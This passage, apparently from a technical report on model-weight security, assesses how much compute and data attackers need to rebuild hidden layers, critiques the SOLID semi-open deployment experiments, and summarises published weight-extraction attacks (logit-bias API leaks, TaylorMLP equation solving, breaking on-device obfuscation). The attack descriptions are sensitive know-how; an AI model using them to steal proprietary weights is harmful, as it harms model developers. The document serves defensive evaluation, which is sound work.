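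Two readings of one paper give 0.6% and 35% for the same two top layers, an almost sixtyfold difference, and neither figure is a true upper or lower limit. Both readings also treat parameters as interchangeable, but a layer should take less compute and data to replace if the rest of the model can easily compensate for its loss than if the model depends on it. Counting bytes doesn't help either, because trained weights can be compressed as much as Brown and colleagues found.

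### Converting a loss gap into tokens

Scaling laws are more useful for judging how good a rebuilt model is. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters and up to 500 billion tokens, and fitted their final losses with the formula that Busbridge and colleagues use, minus its outer exponent $\gamma$:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

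The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. Loss is in nats (natural-log units), so a loss 0.05 nats higher means a perplexity about 5% higher.

Suppose a rebuilt model is worse than the original by $\delta$ nats. The original trained on $D$ tokens, and a model of the same size trained from scratch on some smaller number $D'$ would be just as good as the rebuilt one. The terms for $E$ and for model size cancel, which leaves

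$$\frac{D'}{D} = \left(1 + \frac{\delta D^{\beta}}{B}\right)^{-1/\beta}$$

The table gives this ratio for an original trained on 2 trillion tokens, using the published constants and two later corrections.

| How far the rebuilt model falls short | Published constants | Unrounded constants | Re-fit by Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 79% | 77% | 68% |
| 0.05 nats | 35% | 32% | 21% |
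| 0.1 nats | 16% | 13% | 8% |
| 0.2 nats | 5% | 4% | 2% |

The corrections come from *Chinchilla Scaling*, in which Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and repeated the fit. They found that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which noticeably worsens the predictions. They also found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, which one of the original researchers confirmed. Their fit gives $B = 2085$ and $\beta = 0.366$. It implies about 20 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla, whereas the original constants imply about 70. The last column is therefore probably the best of the three, though the standard error of $B$ is more than half its value.

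In all three versions, the last small improvement takes most of the training. By the published constants, the first 35% of a run's tokens bring the loss within 0.05 nats of its final value, the next 44% bring it within 0.01, and the last 21% close the remaining gap. The loss falls much faster at the start. An untrained model with Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.4, and the first 1% of the tokens would bring a 70-billion-parameter model to about 2.3, against a final loss of 1.9.

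Full recovery is therefore likely to be the part that takes the most compute and data for an attacker too. If the gap left by a rebuilt layer shrinks at the same rate as the data term in the formula, halving it takes about 12 times as many tokens by the published constants and about 7 times as many by the re-fit. This estimate is a guess, because the formula describes whole models that start from random weights. A rebuilt layer surrounded by trained ones could improve faster, or could stop improving at some small gap if the trained layers stay fixed.

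The conversion also affects the relative recovery cost. Suppose an attacker spends \$340,000 to restore Llama 2 70B to within 0.05 nats of the original. The ratio to the full \$3.4 million training cost is 0.1, the threshold that Long and colleagues propose. But training a model as good as the restored one from scratch would cost only about \$1.2 million by the published constants, or \$0.7 million by the re-fit, so the correct ratio is 0.28 or 0.47. Dividing by the full training cost can therefore make a protection scheme look several times weaker than it is.

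A loose tolerance also lowers the apparent amount of data needed to match the original model. The scaling-law formula predicts a perplexity of about 6.8 for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens. If an experimenter treats two models as equal when their perplexities differ by less than half a point, a model of the same size trained on about a quarter of the tokens counts as equal to the original.

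### How far to trust the conversion

All the percentages above are extrapolations, because 2 trillion tokens is four times the longest run that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on two large sets of training runs. The formula fitted well in the middle of each set but badly at the edges, where models had very little or very much data for their size. For runs larger than any used in the fit, its average error was 2.5% of the loss on one set and 5.2% on the other. At a loss near 1.9, an error of 2.5% is about 0.05 nats, as large as the gap in the example. Errors for two runs of the same model should partly cancel, but less when one run has several times as many tokens as the other.

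Videau and colleagues trace the problem to the assumption that model size and data act separately. They restore an outer exponent, like the $\gamma$ of Busbridge and colleagues. The formula then fits both sets better, and its average error beyond the fitted range drops from 2.5% to 2.3% on the first set and from 5.2% to 0.7% on the second. They estimate that a model ten times as large gets about 17% more benefit from each additional token. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports an effect in the same direction for much less text, up to 400 million tokens. A fixed shortfall in loss would then represent fewer missing tokens in a large model than in a small one, and the 35% figure would be somewhat too low for the largest models.

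*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) calls the two-variable formula a generally poor fit with no theoretical basis and recommends fitting a small neural network to the measured losses instead. Miscounting parameters does little harm to the conversion, because it uses only the constants $B$ and $\beta$, and neither changed systematically when Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately distorted the parameter counts.

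Hoffmann and colleagues lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) on a schedule that matches the planned length of the run. A model partway through a long run is worse than one from a run planned to end at that point, so an experimenter who takes the baseline from the middle of a long run will overestimate the compute and data needed to train from scratch. This makes recovery look more efficient by comparison. The formula also assumes that the model sees every token only once (*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, 2026), and each repeated pass over the same text helps less than the one before. Huang and colleagues train on their attack sets for three to thirty passes, so the number of tokens processed in those attacks can't be used as $D$ in the formula.

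The conversion gives the value of a rebuilt model in tokens. It doesn't predict how many tokens the attacker needs to rebuild the model to that value, or how that number depends on where the missing layers are.

### The transition-layer theorem

Huang and colleagues offer a theorem about position. It concerns a simplified transformer in which each layer does only this:

$$\varphi(X) = X + \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XQ(XK)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_Q}\,\lVert X\rVert^2}\right)X$$

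Here $X$ has one row for each token's vector, and $Q$ and $K$ are the layer's weights, whose inner dimension is $d_Q$. The softmax turns scores into shares that add up to one, so each token's vector gains a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. The layer has no MLP block, the part that holds about four fifths of the parameters in Llama 2 70B. It also lets tokens attend to later ones, which language models don't allow.

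The theorem assumes that the weights of all layers stay below some fixed size, and that the attacker lacks exactly one layer, at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way up the stack. All other layers are identical to the original's. It then considers the output, rescaled to a fixed size, as the number of layers goes to infinity. It asserts that there is a threshold $\alpha^*$ between 0 and 1 with these properties:

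- If the missing layer is below the threshold and the attacker's replacement weights come from any continuous probability distribution, the output almost surely has rank one for every input. In the proof, this means that all the tokens end up with the same vector, so the model can't tell them apart.
- If the missing layer is above the threshold, there is some original model for which, whatever the replacement weights, the output keeps a higher rank for some input.

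Huang and colleagues conclude that rebuilding is certain to fail when an early layer is missing, and that the vendor should therefore hide layers below the transition.

The proof splits the tokens' vectors into a part they all share and the differences between them. In the proof, each layer doubles the shared part and multiplies the differences by at most $1+\beta_D$, where $\beta_D$ is below 1 and depends on the limit on the size of the weights. After enough layers, the shared part is much larger than the differences. This gives a threshold of $\alpha^* = \log_2\frac{2}{1+\beta_D}$, which is 0.42 if $\beta_D$ is 0.5 and 0.07 if it is 0.9. The theorem doesn't give $\beta_D$ for any real model, so it can't predict where the transition happens in one.

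A more serious problem appears to be that the proof counts the doubling only in the layers above the missing one. The lemma covers every layer, whatever its weights, so it should also apply to the missing layer and those below it. The shared part then grows by a factor of $2^L$ over $L$ layers and the differences by at most $(1+\beta_D)^L$, wherever the missing layer is. The intact model would therefore collapse in the same way as the rebuilt one. The exception is an input whose shared part starts at exactly zero, since doubling zero gives zero. The proof of the second property uses such an input, but that argument does not require the missing layer to be a late one.

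The doubling lemma is also not true in general. If two tokens have the values 1 and 0 in some column of $X$ and both attend almost entirely to the first token, the layer adds about 1 to each and gives 2 and 1, so the total roughly triples. The lemma holds when the attention shares each token receives add up to one, which they usually don't. Repeated averaging would still pull the tokens' vectors together in a simplified model like this one, but it would do so in the intact model too.

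Even a corrected version of the theorem wouldn't put a lower bound on the compute or data needed for retraining. The theorem doesn't involve training data, the number of training steps or the loss. Its condition on the replacement weights is so broad that it includes the original weights with random errors of one part in a billion. In a real model of ordinary depth, a copy that accurate would behave almost exactly like the original, yet the theorem applies to it just as it does to a random layer. The theorem also assumes the attacker leaves the other layers unchanged, but in practice they can train those too.

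Early layers should also be harder to replace for more ordinary reasons. A new top layer receives vectors that the held layers below have already processed, and only has to turn them into predictions. A new bottom layer has to learn to produce vectors in the exact form that the held layers above were trained to process, and the error signal that trains it has to pass back through all of them. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, hiding early layers protected the larger models better than hiding late ones. The theorem weakly supports this result, which doesn't depend on it.

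### The distillation difficulty score

To decide how many layers to hide, a vendor could simulate an attack on every possible choice, which would take a lot of training. Huang and colleagues propose a shortcut that needs no training. For a set of hidden layers $I$, they fill those layers with random weights and measure the loss of the resulting model:

$$DD(I) = \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta_0(I))\right]$$

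Here $\theta_0(I)$ is the model with random weights in the layers $I$, and the average is over random fillings of those layers and test examples. This score is called the distillation difficulty. The procedure hides the bottom layer, then the bottom two, and so on, until the score reaches 95% of the score of a model with entirely random weights.

The derivation starts from the loss that the attacker has after training and approximates it by the loss before training, plus an error that grows with the distance the weights have moved:

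$$L(\theta_{\text{dist}}) = L(\theta_0) + O\left(\mathbb{E}\lVert\theta_{\text{dist}} - \theta_0\rVert_2\right)$$

Huang and colleagues then drop the error term, on the grounds that training moves the weights of a large network very little. This can't be strictly true, because a model whose weights barely moved would stay about as bad as it was at the start, and their own attacks recover most of a model when only its top layer is hidden. The approximation also leaves out a constant for how steeply the loss changes as the weights move. That constant is likely to be large when random layers sit inside a trained model, so even a small movement could reduce the loss a lot.

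The argument that the weights move only a little comes from theory about very wide networks with a single layer, where the distance scales as $|D|/\sqrt{N}$, with $|D|$ the number of training examples and $N$ the number of parameters. For Llama 2 7B and an attack set of 51,000 examples, this is about 0.6. With 500,000 examples, the largest set Huang and colleagues use, it is about 6. If the attacker trains only one missing layer, $N$ is about 200 million instead of 7 billion, and the figure for the smaller set rises to 3.6. For a budget like the one that trained Llama 2 70B, cut into examples of 512 tokens, it is about 15,000. The theory gives the distance only up to an unknown constant, so we can't tell from these numbers where the approximation breaks down. But the error term grows in direct proportion to the number of examples, so the score can at best describe attackers with small budgets.

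The score measures an attacker's starting loss, but the compute and data needed for recovery depend on how quickly the loss falls from there. This limits what a vendor can learn from the score. It correlates closely with the recovery that Huang and colleagues measure in models of 1.3 billion parameters or more, but all of those attacks use small attack sets. Two gaps with the same starting loss can take very different amounts of compute and data to fill. For example, the mismatched halves of Llama 3.2 1B that Long and colleagues tested would have scored close to the maximum, yet an attacker with the right boundary activations can realign them with almost no compute.

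## Missing weights that can be calculated instead of retrained

Estimates based on scaling laws assume that the attacker has to train the missing weights. Sometimes the attacker can calculate them instead, because the visible numbers determine the hidden ones. The compute and data needed then depend on how many unknowns there are and how simply they relate to the visible numbers. The number of tokens the developer trained on doesn't matter, so a longer training run adds no protection.

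### The output projection of a commercial model

The output projection is a matrix $W$ that turns a vector of $h$ numbers into logits, the scores for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI's small model ada had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens but an $h$ of only 1,024, so every list of 50,000 logits it could produce was a combination of the same 1,024 columns of $W$. An attacker who collects slightly more than 1,024 complete lists can work out $h$ and recover $W$ up to an unknown $h \times h$ matrix $G$, which means getting $WG$ instead of $W$.

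In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) calculated model weights through OpenAI's paid interface, with the company's permission. At the time, customers could add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens and see the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. Together, these features revealed complete lists of logits.

| Model | $h$ | Cost of finding $h$ | Cost of the whole matrix |
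|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | \$1 | \$4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | \$2 | \$12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | \$2 | \$12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | unpublished | \$200 | \$2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | unpublished | \$800 | \$8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five values of $h$ and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers extracted the full matrix only for ada and babbage, with a typical error per weight below 0.0007. In their tests on open models, random weights were off by about 0.02. The method they used learns four logits per query and needs about as many logits as the matrix has weights, so it takes roughly one query for every four weights.

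The output projection holds about 0.4% of the parameters in Llama 2 70B but 21% in Llama 3.2 1B, where it also serves as the embedding. It can't produce text on its own. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it and no obvious way to extend the attack past one layer, because the layers below are nonlinear. They also prove that queries alone can never fully determine $G$, because rotating all of a model's internal vectors in the same way leaves its outputs unchanged.

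An attacker who holds all the other layers can compute the vectors that enter $W$, so $G$ is no longer unknown. Carlini and colleagues note that their method resembles one from 2021 for models with public lower layers and a private last layer. If such an attacker could see complete lists of logits, about 8,200 tokens of text would determine the output projection of Llama 2 70B. The model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the relative recovery cost would be practically zero.

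### What providers changed

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. According to two threads on OpenAI's user forum, *Logit_bias does not work now* and *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, OpenAI made its change in early March 2024. Users there reported that logit bias still affected which token the model picked but no longer changed the returned log probabilities. OpenAI still offered logit bias on its help page in July 2026.

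Preventing users from combining the bias with log probabilities makes the attack more expensive but doesn't rule it out. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the attack is ten times cheaper when both are available together, and describe slower versions that need only the bias. Providers could stop the attack by replacing the bias with a list of forbidden tokens. They could also add a nonlinear step before the output, but this would make the last layer very large. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Swayamdipta and Ren, 2024) reports an independent discovery of the same leak, and finds that the more effective protections tend either to interfere with legitimate uses of the bias or to be expensive to build.

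Interfaces that return only the chosen token can also leak weights. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered the output projection of a small pretrained model from such an interface, again up to a matrix $G$. In exact arithmetic, token choices reveal only the differences between logits, but Chen and Gong show that rounding errors from adding a bias to the logits also reveal their absolute values. They propose subtracting the largest logit from the others before adding the bias, which removed this extra leak in their tests without changing the model's choices.

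Someone rebuilding the model needs only the differences between logits, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The repair doesn't hide those differences. The demonstration used a tiny matrix, 512 by 64, and assumed that the service always picks the top-scoring token and gives repeatable scores. Neither Chen and Gong nor Carlini and colleagues tested a commercial model in use today, so the cost of attacking one is unknown.

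### A release format that gave the weights away

TaylorMLP, a scheme that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, lets a developer publish a model that customers can run on their own machines, but up to eight times more slowly than the original. It is also meant to keep customers from recovering or fine-tuning the weights. It hides the last weight matrix $W$ of each MLP block, along with an offset $b$ for each of the block's internal units. In their place the developer publishes the coefficients of a Taylor series, which approximates a curve by a sum of powers:

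$$\Theta_{i,n} = W_i \odot \frac{\mathrm{Act}^{(n)}(z_0 + b)}{n!}$$

Here $W_i$ is one row of the matrix, $\mathrm{Act}^{(n)}$ is the $n$th derivative of the block's nonlinear function, $z_0$ is a published reference point, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication.

Every hidden weight affects several published numbers, and the multipliers depend on only one unknown per unit, its offset. A unit with 4,096 weights therefore has 4,097 unknowns. Two orders of the series already supply 8,192 equations, so the published numbers almost always determine the hidden ones.

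*Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether missing weights could be calculated for six models, using an ordinary 20-core computer with no graphics card. A weight counted as recovered if it was within 1% of the original.

| Model | Hidden weights | Recovered | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 28 million | 99.99% | 20 seconds | \$0.01 |
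| OPT-1.3B | 403 million | 99.76% | 2 minutes | \$0.05 |
| OPT-2.7B | 839 million | 99.82% | 3 minutes | \$0.07 |
| OPT-6.7B | 2.1 billion | 99.88% | 7 minutes | \$0.17 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.4 billion | 100.00% | 5 minutes | \$0.13 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.8 billion | 100.00% | 10 minutes | \$0.22 |

The hidden weights are about 21% of Llama 2 7B. Recovering them cost \$0.13, about one three-millionth of the roughly \$0.4 million it cost to train the model. Retraining the same weights on even 1% of the original tokens would cost about \$2,700. The few failures in the OPT models come from rounding errors. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how well the rebuilt models perform, but the recovered weights are so accurate that the models probably perform close to the originals.

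Yang and colleagues don't propose a replacement scheme, but they recommend that designers define exactly what an attacker must not be able to do, prove that breaking the scheme is as hard as a well-studied mathematical problem, and try to break it themselves before anyone relies on it. These steps matter more for published weights than for an API, because a developer can't recall a model that customers have already downloaded. Yang and colleagues also point out that preventing recovery of the original weights is a weak requirement, since an attacker may get a usable model without them.

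### Scrambled weights on a customer's device

Secure hardware on customers' devices can't run a whole model, so in many schemes it scrambles the weights, passes them to an ordinary graphics card for the large matrix multiplications, and unscrambles the results. Completely random scrambling would hide the weights well, but undoing it would take as much computation as the original multiplication. The scrambling therefore has to follow a simple pattern, which an attacker can exploit.

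Zhou, Li and colleagues at Tsinghua University show in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that seven published obfuscation schemes use only four operations: reordering the columns of a weight matrix, rescaling them, changing a small number of entries, and adding a low-rank matrix (one built from very few independent columns). None of these hides the columns' directions very well, because reordering and rescaling leave them intact, changing a few entries barely moves them, and adding a low-rank matrix affects only a few of the hundreds of dimensions.

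In this setting, the vendor has fine-tuned a public model on private data, so the attacker can also use the public model as a reference. Fine-tuning changes the weights so little that most columns still point in almost the same direction as in the public model. Vendors usually change the scrambling regularly to prevent attacks, but more frequent changes can weaken the protection because they give the attacker more differently scrambled copies of the same weights to compare.

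Zhou and colleagues attacked five of the published schemes and a combination of all four operations. They used four models with 86 million to 1.54 billion parameters, and measured accuracy on one image-classification task and three text-classification tasks. The attacker also had labeled examples equal to at most 1% of the original training set, which was fewer than 4,000 examples for the largest task.

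| What the attacker starts from | Average accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| The vendor's original weights | 91.1% |
| Weights recovered from the scrambled ones | 90.0% to 90.6%, depending on the scheme |
| The public base model | 62.5% |
| The scrambled weights as they are | 39.6% to 41.1%, depending on the scheme |

The scrambled weights are worse than useless to an attacker who fine-tunes them directly, but they contain almost everything needed to rebuild the model. For BERT-Base on one task, Zhou and colleagues checked each stage of the attack against the true values and found 99% to 100% recovery every time. They don't report the attack's running time or price. The attack needs very little data, but it has only been shown for small models doing classification, and it mainly recovers the result of fine-tuning, because the base model is public. If a vendor kept the whole model private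 from the start, the attacker would have no public base model to compare against, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test that case.

The proposed repair makes each visible column a combination of two original columns, and does the same to the rows. In a prototype, it took about as long to run as ArrowCloak, the strongest earlier scheme. It reduced the average accuracy of the rebuilt models to 62.2%, about what the attacker gets from the public base model alone.

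That average slightly overstates how well the repair works, because the scrambled weights sometimes did worse than the base model, and a sensible attacker would then ignore them. Using whichever of the two did better in each case gives an average of 65.6%, against 62.4% for the base model alone on the same tasks. The largest gain was on one task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, where accuracy rose from 51.2% to 66.9%.

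Zhou and colleagues also tested the repair only against their existing attack, without adapting that attack to the repair, and they don't claim that the scheme is secure in general. Caution is warranted because the 2025 paper that introduced ArrowCloak broke earlier schemes based on reordering and rescaling, and ArrowCloak was broken about a year later.

### Transformed weights and absent weights

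These cases point to a difference between weights that a vendor has transformed and weights that are absent. With transformed weights, the attacker has the original values in another form, and a secret rule would restore them. Absent weights are stored where the attacker can't reach them, and the attacker has no transformed copy.

The size of a scheme's secret usually shows whether the weights are transformed or absent. They are transformed if the secret is much smaller than the weights it protects, and absent if the secure hardware has to store as many numbers as it hides. For example, transforming a BERT-Base weight matrix of about 590,000 entries with a secret reordering, a rescaling and a low-rank mask built from two columns takes only about 4,600 secret numbers, less than 1% as many.

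| Scheme | What the vendor does | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| TransLinkGuard | reorders rows or columns | transformed |
| Soter, TSQP | rescale the weights | transformed |
| LoRO | adds a low-rank matrix, changed regularly | transformed |
| ArrowCloak | reorders, rescales and adds a low-rank matrix | transformed |
| TaylorMLP | publishes series coefficients in place of weights | transformed |
| Unextractable Protocol Models | multiplies weights at layer boundaries by secret matrices | transformed |
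| NNSplitter | keeps about 0.002% of the original weights in secure hardware | absent |
| Magnitude | keeps about 1% of the weights, the largest ones, in secure hardware | absent |
| DarkneTZ, semi-open deployment | keep whole layers in secure hardware | absent |

If a vendor withholds a few singular components of each weight matrix (the simple pieces that add up to the matrix) and never releases them in any form, they also count as absent weights. A low-rank mask is a borderline case. If the vendor never changes the mask, the attacker has only one scrambled copy of the matrix, and the small part under the mask is effectively absent. Once the vendor changes the mask, the attacker can compare copies.

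The fraction of weights withheld predicts how much compute and data recovery takes only when those weights are absent. A vendor can scramble every matrix in a model and call it all protected, but the compute and data needed to undo the scrambling depend on whether someone finds the pattern. Until someone does, the scheme can look extremely strong in a test that retrains the scrambled weights, as it did in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, where accuracy was 40%.

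A small secret can provide strong protection, as in ordinary encryption, where a key of a few dozen bytes protects huge files. But a graphics card can't multiply matrices of encrypted weights at a useful speed. Methods that compute on encrypted data exist, though according to Yang and colleagues, they take orders of magnitude more computation than running the model normally. The schemes in the table avoid this extra computation by using simpler transformations, so each needs its own evidence that its transformation is hard to undo.

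Some missing weights, such as the output projection, can be calculated because only a linear step separates them from numbers an attacker can see. A complete transformer layer is harder to calculate because it contains several nonlinear steps. Exact methods can recover small networks with a simple type of nonlinearity, but Carlini and colleagues explain that none of them scales to production language models. The known options for a complete missing layer are therefore to train a replacement or do without it.

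## Experiments that hide a few layers and give the attacker a small dataset

Huang and colleagues ran the largest test of how well an attacker can train a replacement for a missing layer, attacking five models with 1.3 billion to 70 billion parameters. In the version they presented in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, they call the resulting protection scheme SOLID. It is a semi-open deployment that hides only the bottom layer or two, and they claim that this protects a model about as well as hiding all of it.

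### The setup

In each experiment, Huang and colleagues hid some layers of a working model, replaced them with layers of random weights and trained the result on the complete model's answers. They tested three attacks. The first trains every weight, including those the attacker already has. The second trains only the replacement layers and keeps the rest fixed. The third uses the boundary activations to train the replacement layers by themselves to reproduce the vectors that leave the secure hardware.

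The basic attack set has 51,000 examples. Half come from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with answers, and half from practice questions released with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In the first two attacks, training took three passes over the set for the 70-billion-parameter model and five for the smaller models.

The experiments compared SOLID with three other setups. The first hides only the last layer, as the DarkneTZ scheme does. The second leaves the first six layers open, hides the rest and adds noise to the outputs. In the third, the attacker has no weights and trains a model of the same design from a random start. The table gives the average distillation ratio after the first attack.

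| Model | Bottom layers hidden | All but the first six hidden | Everything hidden | Last layer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 21.9% (two layers) | 21.8% | 22.8% | 77.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 25.3% (one layer) | 24.4% | 25.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.5% (one layer) | 22.4% | 22.8% | 73.7% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 23.9% (two layers) | 22.3% | 22.4% | 88.9% |

With the bottom two layers of Llama 2 70B hidden, 2.5% of the model, the attacker did no better than with no weights at all. The comparison with DarkneTZ is slightly uneven because DarkneTZ hides one layer of that model and SOLID hides two, but a separate run corrects for the difference. With the top two layers hidden, the ratio was 74.9%.

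The choice of attack made little difference. On Llama 2 70B, the three attacks reached 21.9%, 22.6% and 22.4% with the bottom two layers hidden, and 77.9%, 78.1% and 77.4% with the last layer hidden. An attacker who lacks only the top layer therefore gains nothing from retraining the whole model and can use an attack that needs less compute.

Recovery with the top layers hidden varied by skill. With the top two layers of Llama 2 70B missing, the rebuilt model matched the original on MMLU (63.6% against 63.1%) and nearly matched it on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage. It solved only about half as many grade-school math problems (27.8% against 53.2%) and HumanEval programming problems.

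### Why the lowest ratios are near 22%

Although the ratio was 22%, the attacker had recovered nothing that these tests could detect. Eight of the tests are multiple choice, with two or four options, so a model can earn points by guessing. On the other tests, which require the model to produce a word, a number or a working program, the rebuilt models scored zero or very close to it.

A rebuilt Llama 2 70B that guesses on all eight of these tests and fails everything else would have an average distillation ratio of 23.0%. Huang and colleagues measured 21.9% for their scheme and 22.8% with everything hidden. For Llama 2 7B, the same baseline is 25.7%, and they measured 25.3% for their scheme and 25.9% with everything hidden.

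In some runs, rebuilt versions of Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and OPT-350M all scored exactly 37.83% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, probably because they gave the same answer to every question. That would also explain why some ratios fall slightly below the level expected from random guessing.

So differences of a point or two between schemes in the table are noise. The benchmarks also miss any improvement too small to raise scores above the floor. A model with random layers starts with a loss of about 11, slightly worse than giving every token the same probability. Even if training halved that loss, the model would probably still be guessing on MMLU. Loss or perplexity after the attack would have shown whether the attacker was making progress, but Huang and colleagues report only benchmark scores.

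### Which layer is missing

To test the effect of position, Huang and colleagues hid one layer at a time in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and two adjacent layers at a time in Phi-2 and Phi-1.5. The table shows some of the results after the first attack. It uses a slightly different ratio, the rebuilt model's average score divided by the original's, which raises the floor to 31.4% for Llama 2 7B. The three models in the table each have 32 layers, numbered from 0 at the bottom.

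| Hidden layer (for Phi-2, first of two) | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.8% | 26.4% | 29.2% |
| 2 | 30.7% | 27.9% | 55.9% |
| 8 | 30.0% | 27.0% | 71.0% |
| 14 | 31.9% | 28.2% | 76.1% |
| 16 | 36.9% | 28.8% | 72.5% |
| 20 | 51.0% | 29.8% | 71.4% |
| 24 | 68.9% | 42.1% | 77.2% |
| 28 | 80.3% | 48.6% | 85.6% |
| 30 | 86.2% | 64.1% | 87.9% |
| Everything | 31.4% | 26.1% | 25.6% |

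In every model, the attacker did better when the missing layer was near the top, but the layer at which recovery began varied. In Llama 2 7B, the attack failed when the missing layer was layer 14 or lower, and did steadily better above that. In Mistral 7B, which has nearly the same design and size, substantial recovery began only around layer 24. In the two Phi models, only hiding the first two layers kept recovery at its lowest level.

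A vendor can't use the transition-layer theorem to locate this threshold and would have to find it for each model. These results also don't show that the threshold is a fixed property of the model. It may mark the point where this particular attack becomes strong enough, in which case a larger budget would move it toward the bottom of the model. Repeating the experiment with more data on the middle layers would settle this, but Huang and colleagues increased the data only for the first and last layers.

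### How much is missing

For Llama 2 7B, they also started by hiding a small part of the first layer, then hid more and more. The figures use the same ratio as the table above.

| Hidden part of Llama 2 7B | Share of parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One attention matrix in the first layer | 0.25% | 84.9% |
| All four attention matrices in the first layer | 1% | 56.3% |
| Those four and most of the MLP block | about 2.3% | 54.7% |
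| The whole first layer | 3% | 29.5% |
| The first two layers | 7% | 29.9% |
| The first five layers | 15% | 30.5% |
| The first 16 layers | 50% | 30.1% |
| Everything | 100% | 31.4% |

The result falls to its lowest level once 3% of the parameters are missing, and it doesn't fall any further when the other 97% are missing too. This looks like the steep curve that semi-open deployment needs, but every attack in the flat part of the curve failed, and failed attacks don't measure how much compute or data a successful one would need. The flat part therefore can't show that restoring one layer takes as much as restoring all 32.

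The drop between the third and fourth rows is unexpectedly large. With about 160 million of the first layer's 200 million parameters replaced by random numbers, the attack still recovered a third of the distance between the floor and the original model. With all 200 million replaced, it recovered nothing. If each missing weight needed the same amount of data, replacing the last 40 million would have made the attack only somewhat worse. The sudden collapse suggests that training got stuck, perhaps because the last original weights had kept the random numbers from overwhelming the vectors that the next layer receives. The number of parameters that had to be replaced to reduce the attack to the floor also varied between models. It was about 100 million for Mistral 7B, or half a layer, and 7% of the model for Phi-1.5.

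Vendors have a reason to hide as few layers as possible, because customers can't fine-tune hidden layers. Llama 2 7B solved 20.2% of the problems in a standard test before fine-tuning on math, and 29.3% after fine-tuning with all its layers open. With the first layer hidden it still solved 29.0%, but with the first five hidden it solved only 21.8%, losing most of the gain from fine-tuning.

### How small the attack set is

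Huang and colleagues cut every example off at 512 tokens, so their 51,000 examples contain at most 26 million tokens. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion, about 77,000 times as many. Many of the examples are short, so the actual total is lower. If they average 200 tokens, the set has about 10 million tokens, or one for every 200,000 in Llama 2's training data.

The compute was also small. Three passes over at most 26 million tokens take 0.004% of the compute that trained Llama 2 70B, and would cost about \$135 at the prices used earlier. This makes the comparison with hiding all the weights weaker than it sounds. Training 70 billion random weights on 26 million tokens is hopeless, so almost any failed attack will match it.

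To answer the objection that the set was too small, they raised it to 500,000 examples for Llama 2 7B.

| Examples | Tokens, at most | First layer hidden | Last layer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51,000 | 26 million | 25.3% | 86.5% |
| 100,000 | 51 million | 25.3% | 89.1% |
| 200,000 | 102 million | 25.2% | 91.3% |
| 300,000 | 154 million | 25.5% | 94.5% |
| 500,000 | 256 million | 25.8% | 96.9% |

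They conclude that an attacker can't easily defeat SOLID by collecting more data. The table supports this up to half a million examples, but that range is narrow. At 20 tokens per missing parameter, the more optimistic of the two estimates from scaling laws, one layer of Llama 2 7B would need about 4 billion tokens. The largest attack set has at most 6% of that. The two hidden layers of Llama 2 70B would need 34 billion tokens by the same rule, and the attack set has less than a thousandth of that. One would expect the curve to stay flat up to this point whether recovery took only a few billion tokens or as many as the original training.

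With the first layer hidden, only the raw MMLU score changed, rising from 24.3% to 26.4%. This could be the start of recovery or a change in which letter the model picks most often. The right answers aren't spread evenly over the four letters, so a model that always picks the same letter can score from about 23% to 27%, depending on the letter.

The last column is more informative because the attack worked there. Five passes over the largest set brought the model to 96.9% of its original scores, and would cost roughly \$240 and use 0.064% of the original training compute. The relative recovery cost would be as high as 0.1 only if an equally good model could be trained from scratch on about 13 billion tokens. That is very unlikely for a model that needed 2 trillion, so hiding only the top layer gives almost no protection.

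Two features of the attack data make the 96.9% look a little better than it should. The larger sets are also more varied, with added conversations, math problems and general instructions, so some of the gain may come from variety rather than size. The attack set also contains MMLU practice questions. With its last layer hidden and rebuilt, Llama 2 7B reached 110% of the original's MMLU score, and the part above 100% can't be recovered ability.

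### Whether the attack was strong enough

A failed attack is evidence of protection only if the attacker trained the model well. There are several reasons to doubt that the attackers in these experiments did, though none is conclusive.

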